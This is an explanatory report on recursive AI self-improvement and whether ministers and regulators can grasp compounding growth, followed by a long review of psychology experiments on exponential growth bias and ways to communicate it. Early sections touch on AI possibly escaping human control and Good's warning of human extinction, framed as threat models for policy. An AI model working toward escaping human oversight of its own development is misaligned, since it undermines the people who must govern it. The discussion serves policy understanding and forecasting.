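# Whether decision-makers can understand AI that speeds up its own development

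## What the self-improvement loop is and how compounding growth works

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help build newer AI systems by writing code, running experiments and sometimes proposing the next experiment. If the newer systems are better at this work, they can help build even better ones. This is the self-improvement loop, which most of the literature calls recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Compounding growth can look small for a long time and then large quite suddenly. The ministers, regulators and executives who must make decisions about this process mostly do not build AI themselves. Whether they can understand it well enough to decide is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "understand" means.

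In a footnote, *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of possible routes from human-level to superhuman AI, restricts the "self" in "self-improvement" to a structural sense, meaning that AI contributes to the process that produces AI. No program has to rewrite itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the loop as a property of a whole research system, which may include human researchers, laboratories, computing hardware, test procedures and the organisations that use each new model. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term just as broadly, to cover cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and cases where the gains soon die out. This breadth is useful because a narrower definition would assume an answer to the most disputed question, how far the gains will go.

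### Good's argument and present practice

Before any machine could attempt it, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1959) described the self-improvement loop in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, and that whether this led to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled it.

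The most widely cited version appeared six years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

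The first steps are hard to fault because they follow almost directly from the definition. But an explosion also requires the step to repeat, with each machine designing the next, and Ord points out that Good took this for granted. It also depends on how much better each machine is than its predecessor and how long each takes to build, which the argument doesn't specify. Good also started with a machine that beats everyone at everything, whereas the loop now in operation started with systems that do some parts of the job well and other parts badly.

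Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The group of 22 includes academic researchers and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. In their account, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce produces better systems, which enlarge it again. They expect this loop to run fastest through software, because a company can put an improved program back to work almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

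Much of this research is routine work, such as joining up software from different suppliers, finding faults and adjusting the settings of a training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data). *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, a June 2026 explainer in Hindustan Times, describes a well-documented case. Andrej Karpathy, then an independent researcher, had spent months cutting the time needed to train a small chatbot called Nanochat to just over two hours. In March he gave the job to Autoresearch, an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself). Two days later training took one hour and 48 minutes, and five days after that it took one hour and 39 minutes. Karpathy thought none of the changes especially novel, but he had missed them. The agent's progress also slowed, from more than twelve minutes saved in the first two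 days to nine in the next five.

Autoresearch made Nanochat cheaper to train but did not make itself a better researcher. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes between AI that improves the efficiency of a product and AI that improves the efficiency of the research process itself. An assistant that halves the length of every project doubles a laboratory's rate of output once, but growth compounds only if some of that output goes into improving the assistant. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that designs algorithms, came closer to a self-improvement loop. According to Hindustan Times, it found a better way to multiply matrices, which sped up the training of Gemini, the company's main language model, by 1 per cent.

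### Three degrees of automation

At the lowest degree, AI assists a researcher who decides what to do and does it, perhaps copying a few lines of code from a chatbot. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this as Anthropic's own practice between 2023 and 2025.

In the middle, AI does most of the work under human direction. The essay describes one such experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own result and the strong model's result after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people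 chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of production size.

At the highest degree of automation, AI builds its successor without people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, says this degree is reached only if humans no longer direct, carry out, review or authorise any of the work. No company claims to have reached it. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, with people supervising and approving, and did none of the work that the company measured fully autonomously.

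*ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open AI model for mathematics and search, defines five levels of autonomy. At level 4, the AI plans, executes and revises work within objectives that people have defined. At level 5, full autonomy, it also identifies the objectives. The model's contributors rated their own tasks between levels 2 and 4, so no single level described the whole project. Pistillo and colleagues find the same unevenness inside large companies, where AI has taken over much more of the execution of work than of the decisions about research direction or release. They warn that averages can mislead, because people may stay involved in most of a company's work while AI already leads every task in one line of research.

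The share of AI research that AI does is separate from how strongly the resulting gains speed up further research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that AI can assist research, that improvements in AI reinforce that assistance, and that the process can sustain itself autonomously. Evidence for the first does not establish the other two. Even if research were fully automated, the acceleration could still die out. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that self-training works where a computer can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where it cannot. Progress could also compound with people still in charge. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, each person will steer far more work than before, and progress will accelerate.

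Suppose that one round of the loop makes AI 10 per cent better at research, that this improvement yields a further 5 per cent in the next round, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. AI's research ability levels off a little over 20 per cent above where it started. If every round yields 10 per cent and takes equally long, growth continues at a constant rate. If each round yields more than the last, growth speeds up. Which case applies depends on frictions that Chan and colleagues list: good ideas get harder to find, computing power and data run short, some tasks resist automation, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time. There are mathematical models of how such frictions offset the gains.

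### Four shapes of growth

The possible outcomes correspond to a few standard curves. Each curve in the table starts at 1 and reaches 2 after one step. The numbers are illustrative, and those for the S-curve are rounded.

| Shape | What happens at each step | Value at the start and after each of six equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The quantity grows by the same amount | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
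| Exponential | The quantity grows by the same percentage, here 100 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 |
| Super-exponential | The percentage itself rises, here from 100 to 200, 300 and so on | 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720, 5,040 |
| S-curve | Growth starts out nearly exponential, slows and levels off, here at 16 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 14 |

The exponential and the S-curve both start with 1, 2, 4, so someone with three measurements could not tell which process produced them. In practice, measurement errors hide the difference for longer. Anthropic concedes that its own rising curves may turn out to be S-curves, but thinks this unlikely because no capability it can measure has yet bent away from the trend. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an S-curve shows little bend until it nears its limit.

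In some models of super-exponential growth, the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity, so the model must fail before then. Ord shows that growth can also be faster than any exponential without ever reaching a singularity.

Exponential growth is the easiest kind of curved growth to calculate because its doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double, stays the same. An example from AI is the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, often 50 per cent. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this length by the time a skilled human needs for the task. Anthropic puts the time horizon's recent doubling time at roughly four months, compared with seven months on an earlier trend.

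If an AI system can handle one-hour tasks today and that length doubles every seven months, it would handle tasks of about 11 hours in two years, after about 3.43 doublings. If the length doubles every four months, the system would go through six doublings in the same period and handle tasks of 64 hours, or eight working days. One doubling time is less than twice the other, but the results differ almost sixfold after two years. After four years they differ 35-fold, with tasks of about 116 hours and 4,096 hours. Someone who saw the faster trend add one hour in the first four months, and expected the same gain every four months, would predict tasks of only seven hours after two years.

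### Exponential in what?

People often say "exponential" when they just mean "fast", probably because they tend to notice exponential growth only once it has become steep. But exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 2 per cent interest grow exponentially and take 35 years to double. A factory that makes ten thousand cars a day adds to the world's stock quickly, but linearly. Using the word loosely also hides growth that is faster than exponential. If the time horizon's doubling time really fell from seven months to four, no single exponential describes the whole period. The fall could be a one-off change of pace or the start of a lasting acceleration, and the two would eventually produce very different time horizons.

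The shape of the curve also depends on the measure, and the same systems can produce an S-curve on one chart and something like an exponential on another. On SWE-bench, a test in which AI repairs faults taken from real software, models' scores rose from low single digits to near the top of the scale within two years. Scores cannot pass 100 per cent, so the curve must eventually flatten even if the models keep improving. The time horizon has no such ceiling, and it kept doubling over much the same period.

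The choice of measure matters as much inside companies. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic suspects the true figure was lower. Theorists also have to choose what to measure. Ord observes that recent models of the loop often track computational efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of computing delivers, rather than intelligence itself. He writes that an explosion in computational efficiency would be a "labour explosion".

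The claim that "AI is improving exponentially" has no definite meaning unless it specifies what is growing. When the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, scientific output, profit and danger do not necessarily double too, and there is no fixed way to convert growth in one into growth in another.

### What a decision-maker would have to understand

Suppose an adviser tells a minister that some measure of AI doubles every four months, and the minister wants to know where it will stand at an election two years away. At that rate it will double six times, reaching 64 times today's level. The minister can work this out without knowing anything about AI. This is the most basic kind of understanding, working out where a known curve leads. The usual mistake is to underestimate exponential growth by judging it as if it were closer to linear, which psychologists call exponential growth bias.

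A regulator faces a harder problem if nobody can vouch for the four-month figure, because arithmetic can't show which growth curve applies without evidence. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a Georgetown University think-tank, concludes that extreme scenarios of an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance, and that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast the path of automated AI research. AI companies hold much of the missing information, and Pistillo and colleagues complain that the companies disclose it voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own measures. The companies may also struggle to tell which curve applies. Anthropic acknowledges that it may prove impossible to build the tools needed to tell "which trendline we are actually on".

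Rapid compounding also makes it hard to act in time. Suppose a legislature takes two years to pass a law with a threshold that fits today's systems. If the relevant quantity doubles every four months, the threshold will be out of date by a factor of 64 when the law takes effect. An executive who plans a safety review for the next budget year has the same problem on a smaller scale. Chan and colleagues argue that progress in an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. They acknowledge that such measures have drawbacks, including delayed benefits and powers that a government could abuse. Decision-makers who wait to learn which growth curve applies have less time to act, but if they act before they know, they risk a burdensome response to growth that was about to level off.

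Understanding here includes acting in time, because a minister who can recite the doubling time but sets a timetable that doesn't account for it has not understood it in any way that helps. An official who can't calculate the doubling time may still act well by following a rule that someone else prepared.

The following cases test these abilities separately, as far as possible. In psychologists' laboratory experiments, subjects are given the curve and only have to predict where it leads. Long-run forecasters of solar power and world population struggled mainly to identify which curve growth was following. In early 2020, governments had to interpret doubling infections and act within weeks. With AI, decision-makers face all of these tasks at once.

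## Laboratory tests of how people judge exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that stood at 3 in 1970 and then at 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the next four years. They asked for an intuitive estimate of the index in 1979. They took 25,000 as the correct answer, because the index grows exponentially, with each value roughly 2.7 times the one before. Teichman and Zamir (2022), legal scholars who reviewed the research that followed, report that 90 per cent of the participants gave an answer below half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave one below a tenth of it.

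A tenth of the correct figure is 2,500, well above a straight-line forecast. The index rose by 93 points in the last year, and five more rises of that size would take it to only 613. A participant could therefore allow for a good deal of acceleration and still be among the lowest two-thirds.

Experiments like this remove most of the difficulties of real decisions about growth, such as disputes over the data and the sacrifices that acting early requires. If people still misjudge growth, the problem begins before politics is involved. But the pollution task tested more than arithmetic, because participants had to recognize from five numbers that the growth was exponential and estimate how fast it was before they could project it. Many later experiments state the growth rate, which matters when comparing their results with those of the pollution task.

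### More data and worse answers

In a 1978 study by Wagenaar and Timmers, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people extrapolated less accurately when they saw more numbers. The 128 participants, psychology students in Leiden, all saw the same stretches of the same curves, but some saw three numbers from each, some five and some seven. For the pollution series, the shortest version was 3, 20, 148 and the longest was 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. The students had 20 seconds for each problem. Answers based on three numbers were about three times as high as those based on seven, and so closer to the truth.

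This counted against a rival explanation of the bias. Another psychologist had suggested that people fit a polynomial to the numbers, a curve built from squares, cubes and higher powers. Where the exponential reaches about 8,100, the simplest polynomial through three numbers reaches 737. The one through five reaches 2,625, and the one through seven reaches 4,035. If people reasoned this way, more data should have raised their answers, but it lowered them.

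Wagenaar and Timmers proposed that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the numbers are closer together on the curve. Seeing fewer numbers gave the students only a general feeling that "it is going to be a large number", without making them more sensitive to the speed of growth. By the same mechanism, an official might find monthly figures on a fast-growing quantity less striking than yearly ones, although the students in this experiment did not have a month to think about each figure.

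The size of the error also depends on whether the series rises or falls. In 1977 Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, gave 35 students in Utrecht series that fell exponentially, such as the land available per person instead of the size of a population. The students still underestimated the change, but much less than with rising series, and the best quarter of those who predicted a value got it about right. Timmers and Wagenaar explain that a falling series has already covered most of the distance to its final value and cannot go below zero, while a rising series ends far outside the range of the numbers shown. They compare the rising task to asking people to lift a 1,000-kilogram weight, which can't distinguish the strong from the weak because everyone fails.

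In 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers used the growth of duckweed on a pond to test whether people underestimate exponential growth only when it is presented in numbers. People might, for example, hesitate to write down very large numbers. McGowan, Lunn and Robertson (2019) report in *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* that people in this work underestimated steep growth even when the problem contained no numerical series. Wagenaar and Timmers also found with non-numerical displays that more observations made the estimates worse.

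### Two formulas for the error

Wagenaar and Sagaria described the error as a reduced exponent. Suppose a quantity grows as exp(*bx*), where *x* counts the steps and *b* sets the speed of growth. In their model, people answer as if it grew as (α · exp(β*b*))^*x*. Here β is the share of the exponent that a person takes into account, and α is a general readiness to give large answers, whatever the speed of growth. Both equal 1 for someone who judges perfectly. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, β was about 0.20 for most people who saw tables of numbers and about 0.04 for most who saw graphs.

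A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. A person with β at 0.20 and α at 1 perceives only a fifth of those doublings, or two, and so judges the increase to be about fourfold. With α still at 1 and β at 0.04, the figure for graphs, a person perceives less than half a doubling and judges the increase to be about a third. For the pollution index, the person with β at 0.20 would predict about 400. In practice, α was often a little above 1, which raised the answers somewhat.

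When Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants predicted one year at a time instead of going straight to the final year, they multiplied by the same factor at every step, but that factor was too small. Wagenaar and Timmers conclude that people use the right rule with the wrong parameters, meaning that they understand that growth multiplies but underestimate the factor.

Economists who study saving and debt have arrived at a different description. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, model a person who treats part of the growth as compound and the rest as simple. Call the compounding share *a*. If something grows at a rate *i* per period for *T* periods, each unit of it becomes, in this person's mind:

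(1 + *a* · *i*)^*T* + (1 − *a*) · *i* · *T*

At *a* = 1 the second term disappears and the person's estimate is correct. At *a* = 0 the person ignores compounding and expects linear growth. Ten doublings (*i* = 1 and *T* = 10) multiply a quantity by 1,024. A person with *a* = 0.5 would expect it to grow about 63-fold, and a person with *a* = 0 would expect 11-fold.

A person who ignores compounding completely expects 11-fold growth, which is closer to the truth than the fourfold growth expected by Wagenaar and Sagaria's typical participant. The shrunken exponent distorts growth from the first step, so a single doubling looks like an increase of 15 per cent. Levy and Tasoff object that three-quarters of their own sample got growth over one period, before anything has compounded, exactly right. The results probably differ partly because the tasks did. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had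 to work out the speed of growth from a series, whereas Levy and Tasoff's were told the interest rate. A person can fail badly at the first task and only moderately at the second, so β measured on one is a poor guide to performance on the other.

In Levy and Tasoff's formula, the size of the error also depends on the period used to state the growth rate, which is a problem for anyone who reports growth figures. Shorter periods leave more compounding to neglect, so the model predicts larger errors about a loan with a daily interest rate than about the same loan with a yearly one.

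One study measured the tendency to underestimate exponential growth in a sample representative of the US population, using ten questions and paying for accuracy. About a third of participants ignored compounding completely, and 96 per cent underestimated it to some degree. Participants answered online and could have used a calculator or asked a friend. Accuracy was correlated with wealth, but not with age or education. After allowing for income, education and other differences, people who judged compounding correctly had accumulated 55 to 90 per cent more wealth than people who ignored it. This suggests that the questions measure more than skill at puzzles, though it does not prove that the bias makes people poorer.

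### What survives of the first experiment

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called the pollution experiment "seriously flawed" and complained that researchers had repeated its errors for decades. One of the three flaws Hamann identifies is that the target of 25,000 for 1979 was more than 13 per cent too high. The index values are powers of *e* (2.718...), rounded to whole numbers, and the value for 1979 is *e* to the tenth power, or 22,026. Wagenaar had the right figure within two years. His 1977 paper with Timmers uses the same series and gives 22,026 as the best prediction.

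The correction changes little, because half of the target falls from 12,500 to about 11,000. Only participants who answered between those two numbers no longer count among the 90 per cent. The rounding also makes the exact target somewhat uncertain. A careful participant who multiplied 148 by the last ratio, 148 to 55, five times would get about 20,900, but one who used the ratio of 55 to 20 would get about 23,300.

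A more serious problem is that many different curves fit the five index values. The simplest polynomial through them reaches about 4,350 in 1979, less than a fifth of the exponential value. A participant who extended that polynomial correctly would still count among the 90 per cent who got it badly wrong, as would one who expected the government to act on pollution. The 90 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how many people cannot handle compounding. This problem does not explain the whole result, however, because two-thirds of the participants answered below 2,500, which is lower than even the polynomial's value.

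Later experiments avoid the problem by stating the growth rate, so each question has one right answer. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, more than a hundred people estimated the spread of an infectious disease. When cases grew by 9 per cent a day, the median answer was 5,000 cases and the correct answer was 12,923. At 26 per cent a day, the median was 15,000 and the correct answer was 999,253. Even with the rate given, 65 per cent of participants underestimated the spread at the lower rate and 90 per cent at the higher one, although underestimation was less common when the question gave doubling times instead of growth rates.

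The bias persisted during the COVID-19 pandemic, although exponential growth was in the news every day. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an experiment, run during the pandemic, in which 122 participants each extended 20 charts of an epidemic. They underestimated heavily when the charts had linear scales, and most of all when the epidemic was already well advanced.

The bias hardly matters, however, for slow growth over short periods. McGowan and colleagues asked 77 members of the Irish public how much €1,000 would grow to at 5 per cent a year. The median answer was 98 per cent of the correct amount for five years and 84 per cent for 20 years. The five-year median is exactly what a straight line gives. Over 20 years a straight line reaches only 75 per cent of the correct amount, so the median answer allowed for some compounding, but not enough. The participants did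 much worse when they had to imagine paying in €1,000 every year, because they also failed to add up the payments. Their median answer for 40 years was about a third of the correct total.

People have underestimated exponential growth across laboratories, subjects and types of question, and the error increases with the speed of growth and the length of the forecast. But neither the original finding that 90 per cent of subjects gave estimates below half the correct value nor a β of 0.20 should be treated as a constant of human nature. A straight line is a decent approximation to savings growing at 5 per cent over a few years, but it fails within a year or two for anything that doubles every few months.

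### Whether people know that they err

A bias does less harm if people know about it, because they can then use a calculator or ask someone competent. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, tested whether people would seek such help. Students at the Claremont Colleges in California answered 32 questions about compound growth without a calculator, and could earn up to $25 for an accurate answer to one question drawn at random. Before giving their final answers, they said how much they would pay to see the correct answer.

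Students who worked unaided earned $11.33 on average, so a correct answer was worth another $13.67 to them, but they offered only $5.70 for it. By this measure 86 per cent were overconfident, and the students who judged growth worst tended to be the most overconfident. This makes expert advice less likely to solve the problem, because the people who most need it tend to undervalue it.

The students were also willing to pay about $4.60 to use a spreadsheet, though it had no measurable effect on their earnings. On nearly half of the questions, they valued the spreadsheet exactly as highly as the correct answer.

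Offers of money measure confidence only indirectly, because a student who dislikes paying for answers will also look overconfident. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) measured it more directly in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*. They tested 76 business students at a German university, whose first-year courses had taught them compound interest at length. After each of 14 questions, the students gave the probability that their answer was within 10 per cent of the correct one. The average probability they gave was 37 per cent, but only 8 per cent of their answers were that close.

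The students then answered the same questions again with a pocket calculator. This allowed Cordes and colleagues to separate two sources of error. An arithmetical error comes from being unable to do the sum in one's head, and a calculator removes it. A conceptual error comes from not knowing which sum to do, and it remains. The questions came in four levels of difficulty:

| What the question involved | Answers within 10% of the truth, without calculator | The same, with calculator | Students' average confidence, with calculator |
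|---|---|---|---|
| One growing quantity, such as a single investment | 11% | 89% | 89% |
| Two growing quantities added or subtracted, such as the advantage of shares over bonds | 5% | 87% | 83% |
| Two growth processes multiplied, such as returns reduced by yearly fees | 8% | 78% | 80% |
| Several amounts growing for different lengths of time, such as a savings plan with yearly payments | 2% | 10% | 59% |

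On the first three kinds of question, almost all the difficulty was in the arithmetic. These students knew what to do, and with a calculator they also had a realistic idea of how well they were doing. They did badly on the savings plan with or without the calculator, yet put the chance that their answer was close at 59 per cent. They offered slightly more than €8 for the calculator at every level of difficulty, although its real value to them fell from about €8 on the easiest questions to less than €2 on the hardest.

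So people are often right to feel that they need help, but they have little idea what kind. A minister's staff should easily be able to handle the arithmetic. But the self-improvement loop involves several processes that grow at different speeds and feed into one another, so it is more like the savings plan than the single investment. A spreadsheet could therefore make a decision-maker more confident without improving the answer.

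### Experts and the mathematically trained

Experience with growth helps only somewhat. Timmers and Wagenaar report that it mainly raised α in the early experiments. People who had dealt with growing quantities gave larger answers in general, but they were no better at telling fast growth from very fast growth.

A study that Keren published in 1983 offers some evidence that experience helps. Canadians and Israelis, whose countries had had very different inflation rates, estimated the future price of a product from a stated inflation rate. Both groups underestimated the price, but the Israelis, who were used to rapidly rising prices, did so much less. The difference appeared again in a later experiment, after Israel had changed its currency unit, which makes it less likely that the Israelis were simply used to large numbers on price tags. McGowan and colleagues cite the study among the evidence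 that familiarity with inflation and compound interest can reduce the bias. If so, direct exposure to growth may improve people's estimates more than general schooling, which was not associated with accuracy in Levy and Tasoff's US sample.

Mathematical training seems to help people most with knowing their limits. In the Claremont experiment, students who had taken at least two advanced mathematics courses were much less overconfident, both because they answered better and because they were willing to pay more for the correct answer. Levy and Tasoff note that the courses may not be the cause, since mathematically talented people are more likely to take them. The German business students averaged 9.3 out of 10 on a numeracy test, but when they had to rely on intuition, their median answer to questions about future values was still 54 per cent too low.

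Timmons and McGowan (2024) distinguish naive consumers, who project a straight line, from sophisticated ones, who know that growth curves upwards but still adjust too little for it. McGowan and colleagues found a different pattern among 39 people at a national conference on economics and psychology, almost all of them academic researchers. They gave these experts 30 seconds and no calculator to say what €1,000 would be worth after 30 years at 5 per cent. The correct answer is €4,322, and the median answer was €4,500. The experts were about as close on a question about yearly savings, where the median answer was €75,000 and the correct answer was €69,761.

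As a group, then, the experts had almost no bias, but their individual answers varied widely. On the first question, a quarter of them answered less than 58 per cent of the correct amount, and another quarter answered almost four times the correct amount or more. The median of all 39 answers would have served a minister very well, but a single expert's answer could easily have been far off. The growth in the problem was also fairly modest, with the money increasing only a little more than fourfold. For steeper growth, McGowan and colleagues cite the duckweed work of 1979, in which trained professionals underestimated the growth, as did students who had learned about the bias beforehand.

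Levy and Tasoff, Cordes and colleagues, and McGowan and colleagues tested students, members of the public and academics, so their results are only indirect evidence about ministers or the heads of agencies. Officials are under more pressure than a student in a laboratory, but they have advisers, computers and usually more than 30 seconds. They could have someone check any projection before they act on it. It is less certain that they would think to ask, given that a third of Levy and Tasoff's US participants still assumed linear growth when they could use any tool and had money at stake.

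## Experiments that tried to correct the error

People who misjudge exponential growth often do not ask for the right kind of help, so it may be easier to change how advisers describe the growth. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups of researchers tested whether different wording, a short warning or another kind of chart would make intuitive answers more accurate. Some of these changes worked well, at least on problems where the growth continued.

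### One epidemic in four versions

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports an experiment run on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops. The 459 participants were students at Swiss universities. Many studied law or medicine, and none studied subjects such as mathematics or physics. *Intuition and exponential growth* is a later analysis of about half of these participants, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

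The students read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Without intervention, cases would grow by 26 per cent a day, doubling every three days. Hand-washing and social distancing would cut this to 9 per cent a day, or a doubling every eight days. Half the students read the growth rates and half read the doubling times. Within each half, some had to say how many cases there would be after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million. All had to answer by intuition, without a calculator.

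| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days of fast growth | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days of slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases avoided in 30 days by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days until a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
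| Days until a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Days gained by slowing the growth | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Describing the fast growth as a doubling every three days, instead of 26 per cent a day, raised the median answer 17-fold, to about a quarter of the correct number. It also cut the share of students who answered too low from 90 to 67 per cent. This may be because thirty days contain ten doublings, and anyone who knows that ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand can work out the answer. There is no such shortcut with a rate of 26 per cent a day, although dividing 72 by the percentage gives a rough doubling time, here 2.8 days.

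Asking about time instead of cases worked better still. Whether given growth rates or doubling times, the median student judged correctly that the fast-growing disease would reach a million cases in 30 days. Errors look smaller when measured in days, but that doesn't fully explain the improvement. A student who imagined growth slow enough to produce 15,000 cases after 30 days should have expected a million only after about 76. Thirty days is also an easy number to guess, but the median answer among students given doubling times was also right for the slower disease, where the answer was 80. Still, 42 per cent of students given growth rates thought the fast-growing disease would need more than 30 days, compared with 21 per cent of those given doubling times.

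### When the growth rate changes

Governments can usually change how fast something grows but can rarely stop it, so the question about cases avoided comes closest to a real decision. The correct answer is the difference between about a million projected cases without the measures and 13,000 with them. Students who underestimated the fast growth could be expected to underestimate the benefit of slowing it, but their errors were larger than this would explain.

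Schonger and Sele compared each student's estimate of avoided cases with the difference between that student's two projections. Among students who were asked about avoided cases first, 66 per cent of those given growth rates and 76 per cent of those given doubling times gave a smaller number than their own projections implied. As a rough measure of the gap, the doubling-time group's median projections were 256,000 cases with fast growth and 15,000 with slow growth, a difference of 241,000, but their median estimate of the cases the measures would avoid was only 82,000.

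In *Intuition and exponential growth*, some students estimated the number of cases avoided by the measures before they made the two projections. Their estimates came to 37 per cent of the number that their own projections implied if they were given growth rates, and only 14 per cent if they were given doubling times. Neither figure is precise, because each comes from about 50 people and the calculation gives most weight to the students with the largest answers. But the figures were much higher, at 69 and 81 per cent, among students who made the projections first.

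People may have a fair idea of two growth curves and still underestimate the gap between them. This matters for AI because part of the argument concerns a change of pace, such as a fall in the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to four. A minister who understands that both rates are fast may still underestimate how different the results would be. But the experiment covered only part of that problem. The students read both growth rates, each rate stayed constant, and the change was a slowdown that took effect at once. They did not have to notice a change of pace in noisy data or project growth whose percentage rate keeps rising.

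Most of the students already knew about the bias. After the problems, Schonger and Sele showed them the question about fast growth again and asked how most other participants had answered it. Among those who had estimated case numbers, 83 per cent of the growth-rate group and 91 per cent of the doubling-time group thought that the others had answered too low, but most of them had also answered too low themselves. Knowing about the bias evidently did not prevent the error, although the question was about other people, and the students may have thought that they had avoided it.

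### Warnings and smaller steps

In the same month, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, tried two more direct remedies on Americans recruited online. They had already found that people thought recent growth in cases was almost linear. When participants estimated the number of US cases on each of five days in March, their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46 per cent.

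The first remedy was a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine the coronavirus spreading at a steady pace, forgetting that the spread speeds up, and that US cases were doubling every three days. People who read it described the past week's growth more accurately than people who did not, and supported social distancing more strongly. Earlier attempts to warn people had mostly failed, but Lammers and colleagues expected this one to work because they thought people would be readier to learn about a threat to their own lives. A simpler explanation for its success is that the warning included the doubling time, which the comparison group did not get.

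The second remedy avoided this problem because everyone read the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time. One group estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead in a single step. The other group first wrote down estimates for four dates in between, three days apart, so they only had to double a number five times. Their final estimates were 173 per cent higher on average. They also supported social distancing and a lockdown more strongly, and a statistical analysis linked this support to their higher estimates.

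Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the stepwise test in November 2020 with 124 students from introductory political science courses in Germany. They expected a weaker bias, because most of the students had just left school and had heard about exponential growth for months. All the students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and about 50,000 three days later, then estimated the number after another 15 days. At that rate, the number would double five more times, to 1.6 million. Without help, the students did about as badly as the Americans. Those who received advice to double the number every three days, and space to write down the intermediate results, gave estimates 142 per cent higher on average.

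The German advice divided the task into steps, but it also revealed that the number would keep doubling, which the other students had to work out from two figures. Jäckle and Ettensperger concede that this hint could explain the improvement, but they doubt it because practically everyone had heard by then that the virus spread exponentially.

They also re-analysed the American data and suspect that 10 to 15 per cent of the participants did not read the questions properly or answered at random. Careless answers in this task tend to be far too high, so they would have distorted the averages, and the 173 per cent figure is therefore rough. The German students' results were similar and their answers showed no such pattern, so carelessness is unlikely to have produced the whole effect.

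The effect on political opinions looks weaker in the repeat study. Lammers and colleagues averaged the answers about five measures, whereas Jäckle and Ettensperger examined four separately. Students who received the advice rated contact restrictions about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale, but their ratings did not clearly differ on closing restaurants, compulsory masks or part-time teaching in schools. One clear result out of four, from 124 people, is modest evidence. People can also reasonably accept that cases will multiply and still doubt that closing restaurants would help.

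### Charts, numbers and a short lesson

Exponential growth curves upwards on an ordinary linear axis but forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, such as from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000. People who tend to extend straight lines should therefore predict better from a logarithmic chart, as long as they can read it.

*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found some support for the idea that logarithmic charts help people predict exponential growth. Participants read an explanation of logarithmic axes, then saw 20 days of an outbreak and predicted the number of cases on day 30. When cases grew by 31 per cent a day on average, predictions from logarithmic charts were close to the correct number and clearly better than those from linear charts. At 36 per cent and above, logarithmic charts had a consistent advantage only over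 linear charts whose axis ran to 10,000 cases, ten times as far as the data required, which made the early growth look flat.

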